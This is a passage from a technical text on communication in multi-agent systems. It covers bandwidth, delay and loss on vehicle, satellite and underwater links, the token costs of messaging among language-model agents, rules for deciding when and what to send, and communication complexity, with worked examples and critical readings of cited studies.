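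Yang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Fresh, Not Full*, ran the replay test on CoSDH using this link's figures. The data are eight frames old by the time the receiving car can use them. This delay lowered the score on a stricter accuracy measure from 23.8 to 17.0 out of 100. On a separate set of scenes, a delay of eight frames lowered the score by 7.1 points, and a delay of one frame lowered it by 3.8. Geometry helps explain why one frame, a tenth of a second, matters so much. A car 4.5 metres long and moving at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in that time. The overlap between its old and new positions is then half of the area they cover together, and the stricter measure requires 70%.

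The link can carry about 20,000 bytes per frame, or 11% of what CoSDH produces. Even a small overrun can lower the score, because late data miss the frame they describe. In tests on a small set of scenes, Yang and colleagues compared two streams of updates that supplemented the late data. The stream that used 6.1% of CoSDH's bytes arrived in time, while the one that used 11.3% arrived one frame late and scored 5.4 points lower. They calculated the delays from average message sizes, so on a real radio the score would drop more gradually as messages approached and passed the limit.

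Wu and colleagues also separated loss from bandwidth. They let each car send only the laser points that fell on real cars, identified from ground-truth labels, which brought the data below the channel's capacity. Delay was now about 31 milliseconds, but the radio lost 38% of the packets, and detection was still worse than with unlimited communication. Such loss is much worse for long messages. A CoSDH message from one partner fills 29 packets of 2,100 bytes, so if losses were independent and the radio resent nothing, a complete message would arrive about once in a million attempts.

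To understand a message, a car must place the sender's data at the right position and time. Wu and colleagues note that agents' clocks in earlier datasets disagreed by 30 to 50 milliseconds. At 15 metres per second, a 50-millisecond disagreement causes an error of 0.75 metres. Wu and colleagues synchronised their own clocks by satellite and, after the drives, matched laser scans to align positions to about 0.2 metres in most frames. A working team would have to match scans while driving. The radios use negligible energy because they transmit at only a tenth of a watt.

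Cars can avoid most of this load and delay by sending lists of detected objects instead of features. In a test in Dresden, described in *VALISENS* (2025), reporting 81 objects ten times per second used 33 kilobytes per second, and messages took 3 milliseconds on average and at most 5. A free-communication model approximates that latency fairly well, but it fits the bandwidth less well, because one such sender would take up a sixth of the CooperScene channel. Todisco, Andreani and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* that sharing perception data may significantly raise the load on the channel, and they study dense traffic for that reason. A list also leaves out anything the sender's detector missed, so sending lists provides less than full sharing even over a perfect channel.

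### Satellite and underwater links

Satellite links have more bandwidth, but how well they perform depends on the sending rate and the length of the burst. Garcia, Sundberg and Brunstrom (2026), in *Characterizing the Configuration of Starlink Queuing*, sent bursts of packets over Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to a terminal in Sweden in May 2025. They lost almost no packets at 48 or 96 megabits per second, or in bursts of up to 1,000 packets at any speed they tested. When they sent 6,000 packets at 500 megabits per second, they lost half on average. CoSDH's 14.3 megabits per second would be a load of about 0.15 on a link that delivers 96. But the test covered only traffic to the terminal, and a team also has to send.

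A short test can give a misleading estimate of delay. Starlink's delay follows a 15-second cycle and spikes when the connection passes from one satellite to another, according to *Statistical Characterization and Prediction of E2E Latency over LEO Satellite Networks* (2026). A designer should measure over many cycles and look at the worst delays as well as the average.

Radio hardly travels through seawater, so underwater vehicles more than about 100 metres apart communicate by sound. The survey *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives rates of kilobits per second over a few kilometres and up to hundreds of kilobits per second over a few hundred metres. The lowest frequencies carry only tens to hundreds of bits per second.

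Sound is also slow, at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater. Huangfu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks*, describe a node from field trials that sends 1,000 bits per second over up to 5,500 metres. Each transmission starts with a 0.3-second signal that announces the packet. At full range, a 200-byte packet takes

$$0.3 + \frac{1{,}600}{1{,}000} + \frac{5{,}500}{1{,}500} \approx 5.6 \text{ seconds}$$

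to arrive. The confirmation takes another 4 seconds, so the sender learns after about 9.5 seconds that the packet got through. Many underwater networks give each sender a time slot long enough for this whole exchange. With four senders at that range, each could then send one packet every 38 seconds.

Energy matters too. The modems in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026) transmit 100 bits per second at 30 watts and need about five seconds between transmissions. Sending 200 bytes takes 16 seconds and 480 joules, which is enough energy to run a 10-watt onboard computer for 48 seconds.

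In *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Cosimo, Costa and colleagues (2026) measured packet loss off the Italian coast on 19 November 2025. One vehicle sent 100 packets of 64 bytes to another over about eight and a half minutes. Both vehicles then moved to the depth at which sound should travel best, and the first sent 100 more.

| Distance at the start | Packets received at arbitrary depths | Packets received at the chosen depth |
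|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 98 | 59 |
| 265 m | 78 | 35 |
| 960 m | 9 | 15 |
| 1,030 m | 15 | 17 |

Cosimo and colleagues conclude that changing depth helps at around one kilometre and makes no appreciable difference closer in. But in their own counts, reception at short range fell by about 40 packets in 100, and the two gains at long range are small enough to be chance. The test is weak evidence about depth because nobody controlled the vehicles' drift or the direction they faced, both of which affected the signal. The same pair of vehicles, starting 120 metres apart, lost 2% of packets in one run and 41% in the next, so a single loss figure is unreliable.

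At 960 metres, a packet took about 1.5 seconds to arrive, although sound covers that distance in 0.64 seconds. The vehicles sent about 100 bits per second and 9 to 17% of packets arrived, so the link delivered 9 to 17 bits per second. That might be enough for a team in the meeting example, where one bit is enough, if it had time to repeat the message, but a single frame of CoSDH data would take a day to send.

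### What a text message costs a team of language models

Language-model agents in the same data centre usually pass the bandwidth and loss tests easily, because a 1,000-token message is only a few kilobytes. Most of their communication problems come from price and latency.

The team pays for a text message when one model writes it and again when each reader first processes it. It then keeps paying, because a language model remembers nothing between calls. The program that runs the agent has to supply the whole context again every time, including old messages. If a message has $m$ tokens and each of $R$ readers keeps it through $K$ later calls, it costs

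$$C = m\,p_{\text{out}} + R\,m\,p_{\text{in}} + R\,K\,m\,p_{\text{in}}$$

where $p_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{in}}$ are the prices of an output token and an input token. Suppose four agents read a 1,000-token message and keep it through 20 later calls each. The later calls alone add 4 × 20 × 1,000 = 80,000 input tokens.

*Prompt caching* makes this last part cheaper. The provider stores the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuses them at a lower price when the next call begins with exactly the same text. The table assumes that cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price. The normal prices are $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which fit the bills for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in *MACRO-LLM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

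| Stage | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the message | 1,000 output | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| First reading by four agents | 4,000 input | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Twenty later calls by each reader | 80,000 input | $0.20 | $0.02 |
| Total | | $0.22 | $0.04 |

Carrying the message accounts for about 90% of its cost without caching, and half even with caching. But if an agent edits or deletes something early in its context, the model has to reprocess everything after that point at full price. Stored results also expire, so an agent that waits too long between calls may lose the discount. A cached message still takes up room in the reader's context.

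A team may spend tokens on text that no agent uses. Dubey (2026), in *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination*, reports that code-review systems with five agents used between 42,000 and 71,000 tokens per run. Between 29% and 38% of those tokens, or roughly 12,000 to 27,000 per run, were redundant context supplied to agents that did not act on it. Dubey mentions these figures in passing and does not explain there how to tell whether an agent acted on a text. The same preprint also gives a probability as 0.003 where its own numbers yield 0.2. The reported range gives designers a reason to measure redundancy in their own systems, but it would be a poor substitute for that measurement.

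Latency for a language model includes the time the receiving model needs to process the message and produce its next output. Chen and colleagues measured 5.99 seconds per remote GPT-4o call. Whether that is slow depends on the task. In one of the two tasks they tested, seven agents in a simulated city adjusted restrictions during an epidemic, with about one decision per simulated day. Six seconds is negligible on that scale, so free communication is a fair approximation as far as latency goes.

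In the other, eight simulated vehicles drove in a line, and their agents negotiated over acceleration every half second. One call takes six seconds. Each agent made about seven calls per step, so if it made them one after another, each half-second decision would take about 42 seconds, and a minute of driving would take about 84 minutes of computing. The vehicles stayed in formation because the simulation paused while the models ran.

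Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system is too slow for direct control. They suggest consulting the language models only every ten steps and leaving the steps in between to a simple controller. In their tests this reduced the cost per agent for a minute of driving from $17.18 to $1.48, while the spread in the distances between vehicles rose from 0.41 to 0.63 metres. But ten steps last five seconds, and a single call takes longer than that. Chen and colleagues also expect small models running locally to make each call ten times faster. Seven calls would then take about four seconds, which fits within the five-second interval but not within the original half-second step.

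### Errors that make a channel look cheap

Counting messages instead of bits or tokens can hide large differences in the amount of data sent. In the car tests, each partner sends one message per frame with every method, but that message is about 3 kilobytes for the object lists in Dresden, 60 kilobytes for CoSDH and 10 megabytes for V2VNet, about 3,000 times the size of the Dresden message. Units can also be inconsistent within a paper. The text of *VALISENS* gives 33 kilobytes per second for the lists, but its table gives 33 kilobits, an eighth as much. The larger figure is more plausible because it leaves about 41 bytes for each object's position, size and movement, while the smaller one leaves five.

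Designers also tend to forget to count the tokens that agents read. Chen and colleagues' driving agents each read 4 million tokens per run and wrote 0.7 million. Counting only the output would leave out 85% of the tokens and almost 60% of the bill. The input also includes instructions and sensor readings, so to find the cost of communication, designers have to label the messages in every call and count them separately.

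Testing on an idle channel is another easy mistake. Senders compete for the same channel, so a test with one sender can't predict the delay for a full team. With V2X-ViT, one car needed 1.3 seconds to send its data to another, but Wu and colleagues report 7.0 seconds when two cars sent data, more than five times as long for twice the data. The Dresden test logged about 2,700 messages in three hours, or one every four seconds on average, so its 3-millisecond delay may also be lower than a full team would see.

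Finally, a cost measured for one kind of agent may be wrong for another. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication to Completion*, rightly criticise software for language-model teams that treats communication as instant and free. In their simulated office, a chat message takes 3 minutes, an email arrives after 9 minutes and a meeting lasts 30 minutes. Those assumptions suit a study of human workplaces, but applying them to a team of programs would overstate the delay of a chat message many times over. It would also leave out the tokens that the message adds to every later call by each reader.

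## Decide when a message is worth sending

An agent should send a message when the expected gain in the team's payoff exceeds the message price. Let $h_i$ be everything agent $i$ has seen and heard so far, and let $c$ be the price. Agent $i$ should send when

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff} \mid h_i, \text{send}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{payoff} \mid h_i, \text{stay silent}] > c$$

The left-hand side is the *value of the message*. A message has value only if it can change what some agent does. If Jon has already put the potatoes on, a text about fresh fish has no value.

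The rule is hard to apply because the sender has to guess what its teammates already know, and because the payoff from staying silent depends on what they infer from the silence.

### The meeting example with a price

Suppose each message in the meeting example costs $c$. If agent 1 always reports what it saw and both agents go there, the team earns $8.0 - c$. A silent team earns 6.4, so reporting is better if $c$ is below 1.6.

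The agents can halve the bill by agreeing beforehand that agent 1 speaks only when it sees B, and that silence means A. Agent 2 still learns what agent 1 saw every time, but agent 1 sends a message in only half of the meetings. The team earns $8.0 - c/2$, which beats 6.4 until $c$ reaches 3.2. (This works only if messages reliably arrive.)

The agreement also changes what a message is worth. Without it, agent 2 treats silence as no news and follows its own observation. When agent 1 sees B, it expects 6.4 if it stays silent and 8.0 if it speaks, so the message is worth 1.6. With the agreement, agent 2 goes to A if it hears nothing. Agent 1's best choice is then to go to A too, where they earn 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 on average, so the same message is worth 6.0.

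This can mislead a team that applies the rule only at the moment of speaking. At $c = 5$, agent 1 would correctly speak whenever it saw B, because 6.0 is more than 5, but the team would average 5.5, less than the 6.4 it could earn with no agreement and no messages. The agents therefore have to compare whole arrangements before they start, as well as single messages during the run.

### The model with messages

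The Dec-POMDP-Com, the model by Goldman and Zilberstein introduced earlier, makes this comparison precise. Let $\Sigma$ be its alphabet of messages and $C_\Sigma$ the function that gives the price of each, with $C_\Sigma(\varepsilon) = 0$ for the null message $\varepsilon$. At each step the agents act, observe and then choose messages. Each agent needs two policies, one that chooses actions and one that chooses messages. The team maximises

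$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(R(s_t, a_t) - \sum_i C_\Sigma(\sigma_{i,t})\Big)\right]$$

where $\sigma_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s message at step $t$.

The designer has to decide how to count communication costs. In a one-way model, each sender incurs a cost for its own message. In a joint exchange, any agent can start, all agents then reveal what they know, and the team incurs a single cost. Some models also make an agent give up its action for the step in which it communicates, so the agent loses time as well.

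Goldman and Zilberstein proved that a team needs no language beyond its own observations if the agents' pooled observations reveal the state and all messages cost the same. Whenever an agent communicates, it can send its latest observation, because a shorter message would cost just as much and a longer one would add nothing. The result fails when short messages cost less, so message content needs separate treatment.

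### Planning messages and actions together

The most thorough way to apply the rule is to search for the best action and message policies together. *Optimal communication and control strategies in a multi-agent MDP problem* (Sudhakara, Kartik and colleagues, 2021) does this for two agents that each see their own local state perfectly. If either agent starts an exchange, both agents learn both states and the team incurs a fixed penalty.

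Their method uses an imaginary coordinator that knows only what both agents know. Because it can't see either local state, it gives each agent a *prescription*, a rule covering every local state, such as "speak if you saw B, otherwise stay silent". After the messages, it gives each agent a second prescription that maps local states to actions. When an agent stays silent, the coordinator can rule out every state in which the prescription would have made that agent speak. This turns the team problem into a single-agent POMDP, which standard software can solve. The agreement that halves the communication cost in the meeting example is a prescription of this kind.

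Sudhakara and colleagues tested the method on two defenders, each guarding one system. At each step, a safe system comes under attack with probability 0.3. Defending an attacked system makes it safe with probability 0.6. The cost is 20 per step while either system is under attack, and 150 if both defenders act at once. The table gives the expected total cost, with later costs counting for less.

| Price per exchange | Best plan | Never communicate | Communicate at every step |
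|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.86 | 120.42 | 105.86 |
| 1 | 108.45 | 120.42 | 116.12 |
| 2 | 111.05 | 120.42 | 126.37 |
| 4 | 116.24 | 120.42 | 146.89 |
| 8 | 120.42 | 120.42 | 187.96 |

Constant communication is worse than silence at a price of 2, while the best plan still beats silence at 4. In the table, the best plan's cost rises by about 2.6 per unit of price between prices of 1 and 4, compared with 10.3 for constant communication, so its agents exchange information about a quarter as often. Subtracting the price of those exchanges leaves 105.86, exactly the cost under free communication, so the other three quarters of the exchanges in constant communication contributed nothing.

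The same method can handle a channel that restricts how often agents may talk. The designer can set a minimum and maximum time between exchanges and a total number of exchanges for the whole run. The coordinator also tracks the time since the last exchange and the number of exchanges so far. It must prescribe silence if the minimum time has not passed or the total has been reached, and it must prescribe an exchange if the maximum time has passed.

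The drawback is the number of prescriptions. An agent with 20 local states has $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible prescriptions for when to speak, and the planner has to consider them in pairs. A designer will usually need a shortcut for problems much larger than the defenders' one.

### Looking one step ahead

A common shortcut is to value a message as if this were the last chance to communicate. The agent compares its expected payoff if it sends the message now with its expected payoff if no agent sends anything from now on, and it sends the message if the difference exceeds the communication cost.

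This rule tends to produce too many messages. Carlin and Zilberstein (2009) explain that agents using it overlook that they could communicate later or that a teammate could start the exchange. Suppose each message costs 2. A message sent now would raise the expected payoff by 3, while one sent a step later, with another observation in it, would raise it by 5. An agent that ignores the option to send later sends immediately, for a net gain of 1. If it waited, its net gain would be 3.

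A variant of the rule has the opposite fault. Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Agents* considers two robots that have to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot knows its own position but not the other's, and its moves sometimes fail. Whenever the robots exchange positions, they agree to meet halfway. Each robot calculates the best time for the next exchange by assuming that it will be the last, then repeats the calculation after the exchange.

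Goldman and Zilberstein compared this rule with the best possible timing for robots that always aim for the halfway point. They found that timing by working backwards from the deadline. Each step costs 1, each exchange costs 0.1, and missing the deadline adds a penalty. The costs below are averages over 1,000 runs.

| | Moves succeed 20% of the time: cost | Exchanges | Moves succeed 80% of the time: cost | Exchanges |
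|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 71.1 | 0 | 22.3 | 0 |
| One more exchange assumed | 62.8 | 20.8 | 20.7 | 4.6 |
| Best timing | 63.2 | 30.6 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| An exchange at every step, free | 63.0 | 31.5 | 20.5 | 10.3 |

With reliable moves, robots using the shortcut made half as many exchanges as they should have. The shortcut makes each robot plan as if it had only one exchange left, so it waits too long for the best moment to use it. The loss was only 0.14 here because the penalty for each exchange was small and late exchanges were nearly as useful as early ones. With unreliable moves, the differences between the last three rows are too small to distinguish from chance.

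The shortcut did less well at higher communication costs. When an exchange cost 1 and moves succeeded 80% of the time, the robots did slightly better with a crude rule of exchanging positions once one of them had covered 90% of the way to the meeting point (a cost of 21.05, against 21.3 with the shortcut). But Goldman and Zilberstein had found the 90% figure by trial and error, and the crude rule always did worse than the shortcut when the percentage was badly chosen.

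### Planning as if communication were free, then checking

Roth, working with Reid Simmons and Manuela Veloso, moved most of the decision to the run itself. The team first computes the best plan under free communication. During the run, the agents use messages only where the plan needs them. At each step, every agent does the following:

1. It lists every combination of observations that the team could have made so far, with the probability of each. It leaves out what it alone has seen, so every agent has the same list.
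2. It finds the joint action with the highest expected payoff over that list. If nobody speaks, the team will take this action.
3. It removes the combinations that contradict its own observations and finds the best joint action again. This is what the team would do if it reported.
4. If the two actions differ, and the new one is better by more than the message price, it sends all the observations it hasn't yet reported. The others update their lists and repeat the check, since one report may make another worthwhile.

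In Roth's version of the tiger problem, an agent that has heard the tiger on the left once stays silent, because the team's best action given that report would still be to listen. If the agent hears the tiger on the left again, the team's best action given both reports would be to open the right-hand door. Opening has an expected value of 34.2 and listening 32.8, so the agent reports if the communication cost is below about 1.5. If its teammate has heard the tiger on the right twice, the teammate then reports too, and the team goes back to listening.

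These agents are the selective group from the earlier trials, which earned somewhat less than agents that reported everything. They sent 1.8 messages per run instead of 10, with about three observations in each. Roth traces the lost payoff to waiting. When both agents hear the tiger on the left in the first round, their two hints together would justify opening the door on the right. But neither hint is enough alone, and each agent values its own report as if the other had nothing to add, so both stay silent and the team loses payoff on another round of listening.

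Roth's results also show why a gate should be compared with random timing. In one test, two agents shared a broadcast channel, earned 1 for each transmission that didn't collide, and could coordinate over a separate link. Agents that used the gate earned 5.23 with 7.6 messages, the same reward as agents that sent 18. But agents that sent 7.7 messages at random moments earned 5.26, so the gate's timing made no difference. The test didn't include a team that sent no messages, so it's unclear whether the messages made a difference either.

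The method can perform poorly when the message cost $c$ is high. In the meeting example, the shared list favours neither site, so the agents go to A by default. An agent that sees B calculates that this default earns 2.0 and that a report would raise it to 8.0, so it reports whenever $c$ is below 6. On average the agents send one message per meeting and earn $8.0 - c$. Once $c$ passes 1.6, they would earn more by staying silent and each following its own observation. The method doesn't evaluate that option because it compares a report only with a team whose members ignore everything they haven't shared.

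The list of combinations can also grow too long to be practical. In the tiger problem, it quadruples with every silent round and passes a million entries after ten. Roth keeps the list at a fixed size by tracking a random sample, which requires all the agents to use the same random numbers.

*Multi-Agent Policies* (Xuan and Lesser, 2001) uses a simpler test, in which an agent sends a message only when it can't tell what its own next action should be. If every state it considers possible calls for the same action, it doesn't need to know which state is the true one. The team follows the free-communication plan exactly, so its only loss is the communication cost. When no one sends a message, every agent can infer that none of them was unsure what to do.

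The number of messages then depends on which free-communication plan the team starts from. If the plan in the meeting example is to go to A unless both agents saw B, an agent that saw A knows where to go. Only an agent that saw B has to start an exchange, so exchanges take place in 66% of meetings. If the plan is to follow agent 1's observation, agent 2 never knows where to go on its own, so the agents need an exchange every time. Both plans earn 8.0 before communication costs, so a planner that compares only this payoff can't choose between them.

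### Asking instead of telling

So far, the agent with the information has decided whether to share it, but sometimes its teammate is in a better position to decide. *Communication in Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes* (Xuan, Lesser and Zilberstein, 2000) models communication as an agent asking for a teammate's local state, at a cost.

Melo, Spaan and Witwicki, in *Exploiting Sparse Interactions for Optimizing Communication in Dec-MDPs*, applied the idea to two robots that must pass through the same narrow doorway from opposite sides. A collision there brings a large penalty, but elsewhere the robots don't affect each other. Robot 1 can ask for robot 2's position at any step. To plan when to ask, it assumes that robot 2 moves as it would if both robots could see everything. Robot 1's problem is then an ordinary single-agent POMDP in which asking is one of the actions.

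When questions carried no penalty, robot 1 asked everywhere it went. When each question carried a penalty of 0.3, it asked only near the doorway, on its own side. In the version where moves sometimes failed, the published frequencies add up to about 7.7 questions per trip without the penalty and 1.3 with it.

Asking suits this problem because robot 1 knows when it is about to enter the doorway and robot 2 doesn't. In the tiger problem, telling works better because only the agent that has heard two matching hints knows it has something worth reporting. On most channels, a question and its answer are two messages. The assumption about robot 2 is also optimistic, because robot 2 can't see everything either and may be waiting for an answer of its own.

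### Actions that carry information

Agents can also inform each other by acting where a teammate can see the result, as Jon did by leaving the empty rice jar on the doormat. Goldman and Zilberstein call this indirect communication, and they showed that planning for it is in general no easier than planning for messages.

The classic example, from control theory, is Witsenhausen's *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968), in which two controllers try to bring a number to zero. Controller 1 sees the number exactly but is penalized for moving it. Controller 2 can move it without penalty but sees it only through noise. The team is also penalized by the square of the number's final distance from zero.

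Suppose the number is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a move of distance $d$ adds $0.04d^2$ to the team's loss. If controller 1 does nothing, the average loss is 0.96. Rules that move the number in proportion to its size barely improve on this. If controller 1 instead moves every positive number to +5 and every negative number to −5, the two values are far enough apart that controller 2 can almost always tell which one it has received and cancel it nearly perfectly. The average loss falls to 0.40, almost all of it from controller 1's moves.

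In Witsenhausen's example, controller 1's move is both an action and a message. Proportional rules are best for a single controller that remembers everything, but the example showed that they need not be best when two controllers know different things. Like any other message, a signal sent through an action has a drawback, because the agent gives up payoff to choose a more informative action. This may still be worthwhile for a team without a radio.

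### How little communication can be enough

Researchers have studied the smallest useful amount of communication most closely in *bandit problems*, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, whose average payoffs it doesn't know. Its *regret* is the payoff it loses by not always choosing the best arm. In the cooperative version, several agents face the same arms and can share their results.

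Madhushani and Leonard (2021), in *When to Call Your Neighbor?*, let an agent report a result only when it chooses an arm other than the one that currently looks best. Agents choose the best-looking arm most of the time, so they learn about it without help. Results from the other arms are scarcer, and each report may save a teammate from trying a poor arm.

A team that reports every result sends a number of messages proportional to $T$ over $T$ steps. Under this rule, the number grows only in proportion to $\log T$, and as $T$ grows the regret stays within a constant factor of the regret of a team that reports everything.

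Madhushani and Leonard's guarantee is only useful for long runs because of the constants in its formula. With ten agents that can all reach each other, two arms whose average payoffs differ by 0.1, and noise of about 1, the formula gives an upper limit of about 256,000 messages over a million steps. That is 2.6% of the ten million that full reporting would need. Over 10,000 steps, the limit is 171,000, which is more than the 100,000 that full reporting would need, though the true number may be much lower.

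Matching the order of regret under full communication can also be a low standard. Barnea, Lancewicki and Mansour (2024), in *Individual Regret in Cooperative Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that if the agents form a chain, a ring or a grid, this rule guarantees each agent only about the regret it would have alone. They analyse another algorithm that needs about $\log T$ rounds of communication on any connected network. Its regret bound is the lone agent's regret divided by the number of agents, up to a factor that grows slowly with the number of arms, plus a term that doesn't shrink as the team grows.

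A few messages are enough because the arms don't change. A report about a poor arm stays true for the rest of the run, whereas a report of robot 2's position goes out of date as soon as the robot moves.

### Learned gates

When a designer has no model of the problem to plan with, the agents can learn when to send messages. A *gate* is a small trained component that decides at each step whether an agent sends one. Early learned systems such as CommNet had no gate, so every agent broadcast at every step. IC3Net added a gate and trained it by trial and error, using the payoff at the end of a run. That payoff is a noisy training signal because the run may end many steps after the gate's decision.

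Trained agents may also end up never speaking. In the meeting example, suppose $c = 1$ and neither agent has learned to use messages, so the team earns 6.4. If agent 1 starts reporting every observation while agent 2 ignores the reports, the team earns 5.4. If agent 2 starts listening while agent 1 stays silent, the team earns no more than before. The team would earn 7.5 with the half-price agreement, but neither agent can reach it by changing alone. Training then closes agent 1's gate, so agent 2 never gets a chance to learn to use messages.

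Silence may be the right policy, so a message count of zero doesn't show that this has happened. The designer should compare the value of free communication with the communication cost. If the value is much higher, the agents are probably stuck. One remedy is to train them with free messages until the receivers can use the messages, then raise the cost gradually.

In *Early to Share, Late to Save*, Gupta, Yakolli and Gautam (2026) tried to avoid the noisy signal. Two simulated agents followed written directions through photographed buildings. One had to walk the whole route, and the other started halfway along it. Each could send at most one, three or five messages per run. Gupta and colleagues first trained the agents to navigate without messages. They then marked every step where one agent chose wrongly and its partner chose correctly, and trained a gate to recognise those steps. They held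 the gate fixed while training the agents further with messages.

With three messages, the gates opened mostly in the first three steps, and more often when the agent was confident than when it was unsure. Gupta and colleagues conclude that agents should synchronise early and then work independently. As evidence, they measured how similar the two agents' internal states became. In unfamiliar buildings, messages chosen by the gate raised the similarity by 0.072, compared with 0.020 for random timing and 0.017 for sending when the agent was most uncertain.

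The evidence for the gate itself is weak. Agents in another comparison are described as sending at every step until their three messages ran out, and they reached 0.078. This fixed rule therefore did slightly better than the trained gate. The training labels also look misdirected. They mark the steps when an agent needs help, but the gate uses them to decide when that same agent sends. The partner, which has the answer, sends only if its own gate happens to open.

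The agents' success rate hardly changed. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent with the full route stopped within three metres of the goal.

| | Familiar buildings | Unfamiliar buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 43.2 | 9.2 |
| Pair, no messages | 20.9 | 8.7 |
| Pair, gate with three messages | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Pair, unlimited messages | 20.1 | 8.9 |

Gupta and colleagues write that the gated agent beat the single agent in unfamiliar buildings, but in their own figures the single agent did better. The gain over the silent pair is 0.2 points, which is within the variation between training runs (up to 0.4), and in familiar buildings the silent pair did better. Unlimited messages added no more than the gate did. Because communication helped so little, this experiment could not have shown whether a gate sent messages at the right times.

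## Decide what to send when bandwidth is limited

Agents need to send only the information their joint decision requires, which may be a tiny part of what they observed. In the meeting example, agent 1 might pick its site from a photograph of eight million bits, but it can send just one bit, meaning "A" or "B", and the team still gets the full free-communication value of 8.0.

### How many bits a decision needs

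One bit no longer earns as much as free communication if each agent also knows how reliable its own view is. Suppose each agent's view is clear half the time and foggy the other half. The agent is always right when its view is clear, and right 60% of the time when its view is foggy. Each agent is still right 80% of the time overall, so a one-bit report from agent 1 still earns 8.0. But free communication now earns 9.0, because the team fails only when both views are foggy, and then 40% of the time.

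Sharing everything takes four bits, because each agent sends one bit for the site it saw and one for whether its view was clear or foggy. The agents can earn the same 9.0 with two bits if they take turns. Agent 1 names the site it saw, and agent 2 replies with the site where both should go. Agent 2 picks its own site if its view was clear and agent 1's site if its view was foggy. They earn 10 when agent 2's view is clear and 8.0 on average when it is foggy.

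The computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced the theory of *communication complexity* in 1979. The communication complexity of a function is the smallest number of bits that two parties must exchange, in the worst case, to compute it when each holds one part of the input. The theory ignores computing time and memory.

If two agents each hold a string of three bits, they can find out whether the strings together contain an even number of ones by sending one bit, because agent 1 can send "even" or "odd" for its own string and agent 2 can work out the rest. To find out whether their strings are identical, they need three bits. There are eight cases in which both agents hold the same string, but two bits allow at most four different exchanges, so at least two of those cases would produce the same exchange. Suppose these are the case where both hold 101 and the case where both hold 100. If one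 agent held 101 and the other 100, neither would notice any difference, so they would produce that same exchange and wrongly conclude that the strings match.

By the same argument, comparing strings of $n$ bits requires sending $n$ bits. The earlier question requires only one, even though it also has a yes-or-no answer that depends on every bit of the input.

The agents can compare their strings with far fewer bits if they accept a small risk of error. Before they start, they agree on a random selection of positions. Each agent counts the ones at those positions in its own string, and agent 1 sends "even" or "odd" to agent 2, which compares it with its own result. If the strings are identical, the results always match. If the strings differ, the results differ half the time. For 101 and 100, for example, they differ whenever the selection includes the third position. After 20 independent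 selections, the chance of missing a difference is about one in a million. Two agents can therefore use 20 bits to check whether their copies of a plan match, however long the plan is.

### When the agents split a long input

When a text is too long for one language model's context, a team of models may have to split it, with each agent reading only a part. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) worked out how much such agents have to communicate. They divide an input of length $N$ equally among $w$ agents and model each agent as a simplified Transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. They measure communication in one-token messages rather than bits, and time as the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence.

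| Task | Messages | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup: find the value that belongs to a given key | constant | constant |
| State tracking: follow a sequence of changes to its end | proportional to $w$ | at most proportional to $N/w + \log w$ |
| A chain of $k$ facts, each needed to find the next | proportional to $k$ | proportional to $k$ |

Lookup needs little communication because a Transformer can compare a key with everything in its context at once, and only one worker will find a match. That worker sends the value to a manager, which gives the answer. The number of messages stays constant only if the manager treats silence as "not found". In the experiments, the workers had to report "NOT_FOUND", so the manager still read one reply from every worker.

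The simplest state-tracking task is to decide whether a string contains an even number of ones. Every agent except the one that gives the answer has to send something, because changing any single bit changes the answer. Suppose four agents hold two bits each of 11100100. They find that their parts are even, odd, odd and even. Agent 1 then reports to agent 2, which finds that the first half is odd, while agent 3 reports to agent 4, which finds that the second half is odd. Finally, agent 2 reports to agent 4, which finds that the total is even. The agents read their parts at the same time, so the team finishes sooner than a single agent would, although the total work is about the same.

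A chain of facts offers no such saving. If a team needs to name the boss of George's friend, one agent may know that the friend is Mary and another that Mary's boss is Paula. The second agent can't look up the boss until the first sends it the name Mary. When $k$ links are spread over different agents, the team needs about $k$ rounds of question and answer, and a single agent with all the facts would also need about $k$ steps. The only benefit of splitting the facts is that the team can handle more of them than fit in one context. An agent could instead send all its facts at the start, but that replaces many short messages with one very long one.

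Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also proved that a team can't save time without communicating more. If a constant number of messages is enough no matter how finely the designer divides the input, a single agent can solve the task in a constant number of steps, so there is no time to save. These results depend on the strengths of Transformers. Lookup would be harder for agents built from recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, but state tracking might be easier.

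To test the theory, they gave Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters fixed communication protocols and ran each setting 100 times. They compared these protocols with a vote among eight copies of the model that each read the whole input. In a search for one fact in a long document, the vote became less accurate as the document grew, but agents that each read only a part did not. On strings of 16 to 512 bits, combining partial results in stages beat the alternatives, especially for long strings. On chains of facts, the question-and-answer protocol generally won, and its lead grew with the number of links. The vote sometimes won when there were only four links, probably because the question-and-answer protocol can fail at every round.

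This test doesn't isolate the effect of communication, because each voting agent also had to read far more text. It does show that small messages have a fixed overhead. Splitting the strings into the smallest pieces slightly increased the time, because the models repeated the question and explained the procedure in every reply.

Errors also add up. If each call goes wrong independently with probability $\varepsilon$ and the team combines results through $M$ calls, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues calculate that the final even-or-odd answer is wrong with probability

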